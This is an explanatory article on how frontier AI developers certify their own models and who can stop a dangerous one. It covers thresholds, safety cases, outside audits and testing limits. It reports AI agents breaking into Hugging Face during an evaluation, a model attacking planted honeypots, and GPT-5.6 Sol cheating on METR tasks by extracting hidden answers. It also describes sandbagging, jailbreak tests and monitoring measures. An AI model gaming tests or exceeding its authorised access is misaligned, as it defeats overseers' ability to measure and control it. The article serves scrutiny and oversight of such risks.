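# Self-certification in frontier AI safety, and the power to stop a dangerous model

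## What is self-certification, and what does it leave out?

In AI safety, self-certification means that the company that builds an AI model also judges whether the model is safe enough and declares that it is. The company writes the safety standard, runs the tests or hires someone to run them, and decides what the results mean. Self-certification matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because the potential harms are very large: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, or a model that copies itself and acts beyond anyone's control.

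There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines it as a model no more than a year behind the best one on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers have preferred quantities that an official can count. California's threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" (DLA Piper, 2025). A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the threshold, wherever a given law sets it.

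### Safety frameworks and their history

A frontier developer usually judges its model against its own *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangers the developer tests for, at what level it will act, and how. That level is called a *capability threshold*. One example is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Past that point, the developer has committed to stronger *safeguards*, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access, or better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer reports its test results and its assessment of the risk in a *system card*, published with the model.

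AI developers use thresholds because they can't be sure what their next model will do, whereas most manufacturers know roughly what their next product will do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked readers in 2023 to imagine a car industry where any new car might unexpectedly have a rocket booster.

The idea of fixing the response in advance came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will catch the warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can check that it keeps its word. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately. A month after publication, it edited its passage on this because readers worried that it would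 seem to offer such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outran the precautions for their level. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed up to something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the text, under which the companies set their own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety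 Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so by METR's count at least eight of the twenty signatories had yet to publish one.

Legislators then gave the voluntary document legal force. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly's analysis describes it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the developer still chooses most of what goes into it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design on the grounds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that AI changes so fast that writing detailed rules early may entrench bad ones, while waiting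 may leave the public exposed. Under this design, companies choose the precautions and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the claims.

### First, second and third parties

Other industries had terms for this long before AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for terms in testing and certification, classifies assessments by who performs them. An assessment is *first-party* when the maker or owner of the thing performs it, as when a developer tests its own model. It is *second-party* when someone with a user's interest performs it, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. It is *third-party* when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

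ISO and IEC reserve the term "certification" for a third party's statement and call the maker's own statement a "declaration". Under those definitions, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, though ordinary usage is looser.

A less obvious part of the definition matters more for AI. If the maker controls an outside consultant who acts on its behalf, the consultant's work still counts as first-party. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders usually get to see a frontier developer's private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even a scrupulous tester working on such terms may be close to first-party.

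Reformers have proposed several arrangements that would give outsiders a larger role. In a *third-party audit*, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the developer's claims and practices. An *independent verification organisation* is a private body, licensed or recognised by a government, that does this work according to set standards. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff, which makes it easier to learn things and perhaps harder to stay independent.

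First-party assurance is still a legitimate practice. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, calls the supplier's declaration "by far the most common" practice for products on the world market. The declaration puts a claim on record, the supplier must have evidence for it, and when the declaration is public, others can verify or challenge it. But the American standards body ANSI lists high risk from non-compliance as one reason third-party testing may be appropriate.

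Brundage and colleagues think a frontier AI developer has too strong a conflict of interest for its word to be enough. The company must say when a model is too risky to release while it races to improve its models, ship them and hold its market share. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on anyone lying, since a team can be honest and still run only the tests it has time for.

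Even if the examiner is perfect, a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee in itself under the ISO/IEC standard. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it, but doing so does not remove the product from use. Removal requires an authority that does not come with the job of assessor. That is presumably one reason why NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* lists government separately from the three parties, with a "unique role" where regulation is involved.

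### From rule to effect

The six steps between a written rule and a halted model form an *enforcement chain*. The table's third column shows who holds each step under pure self-certification, and the last column gives the corresponding detail from Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Step | What happens | Who holds it | Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Someone fixes the level of danger that calls for action | The developer, which can also amend it | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies |
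| Test | Someone measures the model | The developer, or testers it chooses | The company tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| Finding | Someone declares whether the model has reached the level | The developer | The company judges whether a warning is real or the test was too cautious |
| Decision | Someone chooses the response | The developer's executives | The chief executive and security chief confer on deleting a model that has already passed the next level |
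| Order | Someone with authority requires the halt | The developer's executives, instructing their own staff | Management tells staff to pause |
| Compliance | Someone checks that the halt happens and lasts | The developer | A designated employee reports to the board and the trust each quarter |

("Effective compute" is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved.)

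Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six below a threshold, so that training should not pass the threshold between tests. If a warning came and the precautions were not ready, the company would pause and investigate. If it then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This procedure is sensible because early tests do give false alarms, but it lets the company that wants to continue training decide whether an alarm is false.

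A car inspection shows what the last steps contribute. A mechanic measures the brakes, finds them worn below the legal minimum and correctly fails the car. Whether the car goes back on the road then depends on the registry, which can refuse to renew its papers, and the police, who can take it off the street. Without them, the owner can still drive it home. Most owners would get the brakes fixed anyway because they want brakes that work. An owner with a delivery to make that afternoon might not, and a better mechanic would not change that.

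*Detection* is finding out that a model is dangerous, or that a developer has broken a rule. *Stopping power* is the legal and practical ability to halt a model's training, internal use or release against its developer's wishes. Audits, better tests and incident reports can greatly improve detection without adding any stopping power. Brundage and colleagues accept a version of this point about their own proposal, writing that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards to audit against and strong incentives for companies to comply. Stopping power also depends on detection, since an official who can halt any model but knows nothing about what goes on inside the company can't tell when to act.

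Detecting a dangerous model can lead its developer to stop even if nobody orders it to. A damning report may frighten customers, investors or the company's own engineers, and much of the case for transparency laws depends on this kind of publicity. But the developer still decides by judging its own interests, so publicity is weakest where the developer stands to gain most from continuing.

The definition of stopping power includes the word "practical" because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and an order to the developer will not bring the copies back. It includes "internal use" because *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, can itself cause harm, so for some dangers it is too late to act at release. METR's 2023 recipe already called for a developer to withhold a model from its own staff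 if the developer could not keep users from getting the model's help with bioweapons.

### A promise, a penalty and an order

People often say that a company "has to" stop when its model proves dangerous. They may mean that the company promised to stop, that it will be penalized if it doesn't, or that someone can force it to.

Anthropic's 2023 commitment was a promise, and so was the Seoul undertaking "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. Such promises can have substance. Anthropic, for example, undertook to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. They also have exceptions, usually for a stated reason. Anthropic allowed for a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling threatened imminent catastrophe. METR would have let a developer continue if its rivals' scaling posed an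 unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. The larger weakness is that developers can rewrite their promises, and the people those promises protect may be unable to enforce them. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

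New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher fine is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. A large enough penalty would deter almost any company, but a small one works more like a fee. Whatever the size of the penalty, the company can keep running the model while it contests the case.

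A shutdown order takes the decision to stop a model away from its developer. Two American proposals from November 2026, neither of them law, would handle such orders differently. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises recommendations that Newsom unveiled on 18 November, which would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also make developers prepare verified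 procedures for shutting their models down, because an order does little if the developer has no reliable way to carry it out.

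## How do developers assess and certify their own models?

A developer assessing its own model begins by choosing which dangers to look for and ends by publishing an account of its reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) organise this work quite differently, but under all three frameworks the company and its own governing bodies make the decisions.

### Which dangers, and where the thresholds go

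Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do before, and that its harm must be either too sudden or too lasting to put right afterwards.

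OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the examples of a model that copies itself onto other machines, one that gets around its safety mechanisms, and one that deliberately does badly on tests (*sandbagging*). OpenAI was still developing ways to measure these. That is a fair reason for not setting a threshold yet, but it leaves a gap, because sandbagging would also make tests for the three dangers that do have thresholds unreliable.

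Developers with similar products disagree about what belongs on the list. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of influence operations. Google kept it in, and in September 2026 raised its security level for manipulation, cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

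Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI gave a model its highest rating two months later. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the policy to its most central measures and that it deals with other risks elsewhere. It may well do so, but a cyber finding at Anthropic would not trigger any action under this policy.

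The thresholds themselves are sentences, and their wording matters a great deal. OpenAI uses two levels. A *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A *Critical* capability could open up routes that did not exist before. Google sets "critical capability levels", and in September 2026 it added lower, "tracked" levels beneath those for CBRN weapons and misalignment, as Rijo reports. (A *misaligned* model is one that pursues ends its developer did not intend.)

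Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress had doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

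In July Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. The tools would be making a dramatic difference in that case, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway progress. Someone more concerned with how much of the research AI was doing would have set a different threshold.

Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those amendments changed a capability threshold or how the company applies it. It published each change with a reason, and the reasons are mostly sensible. But anyone checking whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know which version of the policy is being used.

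### From a test score to a finding

Developers run automated benchmarks, which are easy to repeat whenever a model changes. They also bring in specialists to try the model on realistic problems, and hire *red teams* to attack the model and its safeguards as an adversary would. Much of the work is *elicitation*, or getting the model to show the best it can do. For CBRN weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October on the company's new frontier model, includes a threat model, separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels, independent external testing, and a check on whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose.

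Anthropic started with a fixed schedule and fixed margins, and has since dropped most of them. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin between the model under test and the next threshold, because the science of evaluation could not support such an exact figure. Anthropic no longer names the decisive tests in advance, and instead asks its staff for a reasoned case about where the model stands relative to the threshold.

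There is a good argument for relying on a reasoned case instead of a fixed test. A test fixed in 2023 would reveal little about a model in 2026, and a company that kept using it could pass every time and learn nothing. The drawback is that failing its own fixed test can embarrass a company, while a reasoned case that it writes afterwards is much less likely to.

The current schedule also depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on its models every three to six months. It must provide an extra analysis when it releases a model that it "determines" to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the extra analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic takes longer to make that determination, the analysis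 can also come later.

OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research, where it runs inside *sandboxes* (sealed computing environments), to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI says Astra, its flagship model of 2026, also had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company would use it more widely in-house.

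Developers have to judge what the test scores mean. A threshold describes a real-world outcome, such as a person with basic training making a pathogen. Nobody can run that experiment, so the tests measure parts of the task, such as whether the model can plan a protocol or spot a mistake in one. Whether a model that does well on the parts could help someone complete the whole task is a judgement, and reasonable experts will disagree about it. Developers therefore have ways of acting before they are sure. They say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, or they "treat" it as having crossed. Both phrases put the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, but the company decides when to use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, points out that the framework has almost nothing on the evaluations themselves, so readers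 have to consult the system cards to find out how strict OpenAI has been.

### Safeguards and signatures

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this commitment is weak because the text is vague about how sure the company must be, and in 2025 OpenAI had yet to work out what it would do about a Critical model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

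Anthropic separates what it promises from what it recommends. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause and lists, in two columns, the safeguards the company plans whatever its rivals do and the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter safeguards "unilaterally". It will hold itself to a similar standard if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and will match its rivals if they can all make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments the company won't follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do net good, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The preference for honesty seems right,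 but the change also means that the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its rivals are less strict than what it believes safety requires.

A small number of people at each company certify its models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are informed afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies'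 models already pose. Requiring further approval in this case is sensible, because a company can easily use that argument as an excuse.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the company's scaling policy, interprets it, approves deployments under it and receives reports of violations. To address the conflict of interest between these roles, Anthropic lets staff report to another executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate.

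| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025 text, with 2026 changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Critical levels for dangers including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment; lower tracked levels for some |
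| What crossing one requires | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: during development too | The company's own planned safeguards; the stricter industry-wide ones only in certain competitive situations | Stronger security, and a safety case before general release |
| Who signs off | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust as well if marginal risk is central | A corporate governance body |
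| Who may amend the text | OpenAI | The board, consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Google |
| Outside review promised | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Full review of a heavily redacted report on a model past the research threshold, or at the Trust's request; a yearly check on procedure | The Argon report includes independent external testing |

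OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the published report omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusion. Otherwise, the Trust can ask for a review, a power it has held since April 2026, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, and Anthropic has committed to choosing people whose income doesn't depend wholly on companies like itself. At least 200 employees also see each unredacted report, which presumably makes it harder to publish something the staff know to be false.

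Developers also write a second set of documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks named in California's and the EU's laws, for models OpenAI has released and in some cases for models in internal use. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May 2026, the company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise calls its policy "voluntary" and handles legal requirements in separate documents. A developer's best-known safety document is therefore not always the one a regulator can cite.

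### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the fullest public example of a developer taking a model through its own framework at the highest level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. This finding was provisional, based on a few days of internal test results and expert assessments, and OpenAI had reached it only the night before. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet a new security standard and planned outside testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August, it required its strictest security level for work on the model, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

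The firm finding came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all levels of severity in many hardened critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

Astra first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this version, Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Specialists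 then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of exploits that let a web page break out of the browser and run commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

This evidence is strong but doesn't quite meet the threshold, because a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI extrapolated in the cautious direction, against its commercial interest. Its decision is evidence against the view that companies will always find a reason to certify themselves as harmless.

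In the same post, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It had to guard against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra launching one unasked. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a set of *jailbreak* tests, which use tricks to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59 per cent. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, and OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch those, including classifiers that screen traffic and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

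OpenAI based its test for unauthorised action on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted *honeypots*, tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack to avoid doing the task. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

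The framework sets no numerical threshold for judging whether 91.5 per cent is sufficient. Its standard is "sufficiently minimize", and people at OpenAI decided that the layers together met it 25 days after they had first suspected a problem, while a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the detailed evidence would follow in the system card at launch, and that OpenAI would not tell reporters when that would be. The launch came two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. Outsiders who doubted that the safeguards were sufficient therefore got the full evidence only when the model was released.

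### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, is less dramatic and probably more typical of certifications. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that the model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low". These three findings need quite different evidence to support them.

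CB-1 is the easy level to handle because Anthropic already has protections for models that reach it, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It has promised to maintain or improve them. Treating one more model as dangerous in this way takes little extra work, so Anthropic doesn't need to prove that the model is.

A negative finding on CB-2 takes more work. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The test is whether the model could stand in for a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred, at every stage from designing an agent to spreading it. The threshold concerns harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. To find that a model has not reached it, Anthropic has to show that the model still can't do some necessary part of the work, and fewer such parts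 remain as models improve.

If the answer had been yes, Anthropic would have been committed to rather less than it thinks safety requires, even though this seems to be the most consequential finding. Anthropic recommends that developers past this threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. It thinks this would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale drawn up by RAND, an American research institute. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to offer governments policy proposals on early detection.

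"Low" is a claim about how the model will behave and how well the company would notice, whereas the CB thresholds concern what the model can do. The policy has no scale that includes "low". Under its industry-wide recommendations, a developer should make a strong case that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, using evidence from the limits of their abilities, from monitoring and from their observed tendencies. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but declines to guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

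### Safety cases

A finding like "low" is only as good as the argument behind it, which engineers in other fields call a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It states what "safe enough" means, breaks that into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the modest principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

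Unlike a list of test results, a safety case requires someone to make the whole argument. A company can pass forty tests without noticing that none of them bears on what could go wrong. If it has to write "this model will not sabotage our research, because...", it can see which claims have no evidence to support them.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, took on an assessment of this kind when OpenAI gave it and three other outside evaluators access in November 2026. It will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion; strong tests do not bring it out; models have not attempted it in internal use; and if a model reasoned its way towards it, the reasoning would be detectable.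 Each claim calls for different evidence, from training data to logs of daily use. If the fourth claim is false, the third is much weaker, because attempts may have occurred without anyone being able to see them in the logs.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Most certification happens before release, and the proposal would move the decision earlier, into training. The timing matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a model that OpenAI had not released.

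The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean their training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They would track whether a model can tell that it is being tested, and set a level of this awareness that would block further work. They would use earlier versions of the model to find weaknesses in the sandbox by attacking it. They would keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, and use an alert system that calls a person and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes these measures and notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment.

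OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet achieved full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone can make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit it to a review.

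The harder problem is deciding who judges whether a safety case is convincing. A developer that approves its own safety case is still certifying itself, though with better documentation. Anthropic, which has moved its own policy from lists of controls to arguments of this sort, concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

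OpenAI has moved some way towards common standards. On 1 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They favour basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

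## What do the developers' tests miss?

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as only a "lower bound". Yet developers rely on these failures when they declare a model to be below a threshold.

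### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers *under-elicit* a model when they fail to draw out an ability that it has. Safety training is a common cause, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer unless the testers correct for it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, many of them about laboratory know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI starts to worry at 80 per cent, the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, Astra gained about 16 questions and its score rose to 90 per cent.

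OpenAI's correction is deliberately cautious and gives an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its most serious biology tests. But on one of them, about how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so removing the refusals evidently doesn't guarantee that testers see the model's best performance.

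Testers also run out of time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Users have a released model for months, and they try things that no tester thought of.

A low score might come from a weak model or from rushed testing, and people who read a published score usually can't tell how hard the testers tried. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or makes clear whether the results generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

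### Tests that models outgrow

A test can distinguish between models only while they still get some of it wrong. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to decide whether a model had reached the High level for cyberattacks, because recent models had reached the tests' ceiling. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. It also crossed the threshold for concern on three of the four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three.

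A model that reaches the maximum score on a test has probably crossed the threshold the test was built for, but nobody can tell by how much. Developers therefore write harder tests, but then have to guess what score should worry them. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI replaced two old tests with three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data, which a model can't have memorised. After surveying 14 outside experts, it provisionally set the scores that would cause concern, and it admitted for each new test that choosing a score was difficult.

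Astra fell well short on all three tasks. That is reassuring, but the tasks don't closely resemble the real danger. One involves a well-studied human protein, and another involves viruses that infect only bacteria.

Scores can also be too high. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given in one ExploitBench task, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that. In one of the retired biology tests, a label in the software revealed how many of the answers were correct, and some earlier versions of the model noticed. A model that uses such a clue may score well without knowing more about proteins.

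### METR's three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, could complete. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is called the *50 per cent time horizon*. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide but usable.

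The difficulty with Sol was cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

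| How METR marks a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – | Sol gets credit for work it didn't do, and the figure is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

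The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you're in boots.

None of the three methods can correct for the cheating afterwards, because a model that takes a shortcut hasn't shown whether it could do the task properly. METR failed to measure Sol's software skill, but it learned something about Sol's conduct from the cheating. Finding a hole in a test environment takes skill, and choosing to use it is the sort of behaviour that worries people about more powerful models.

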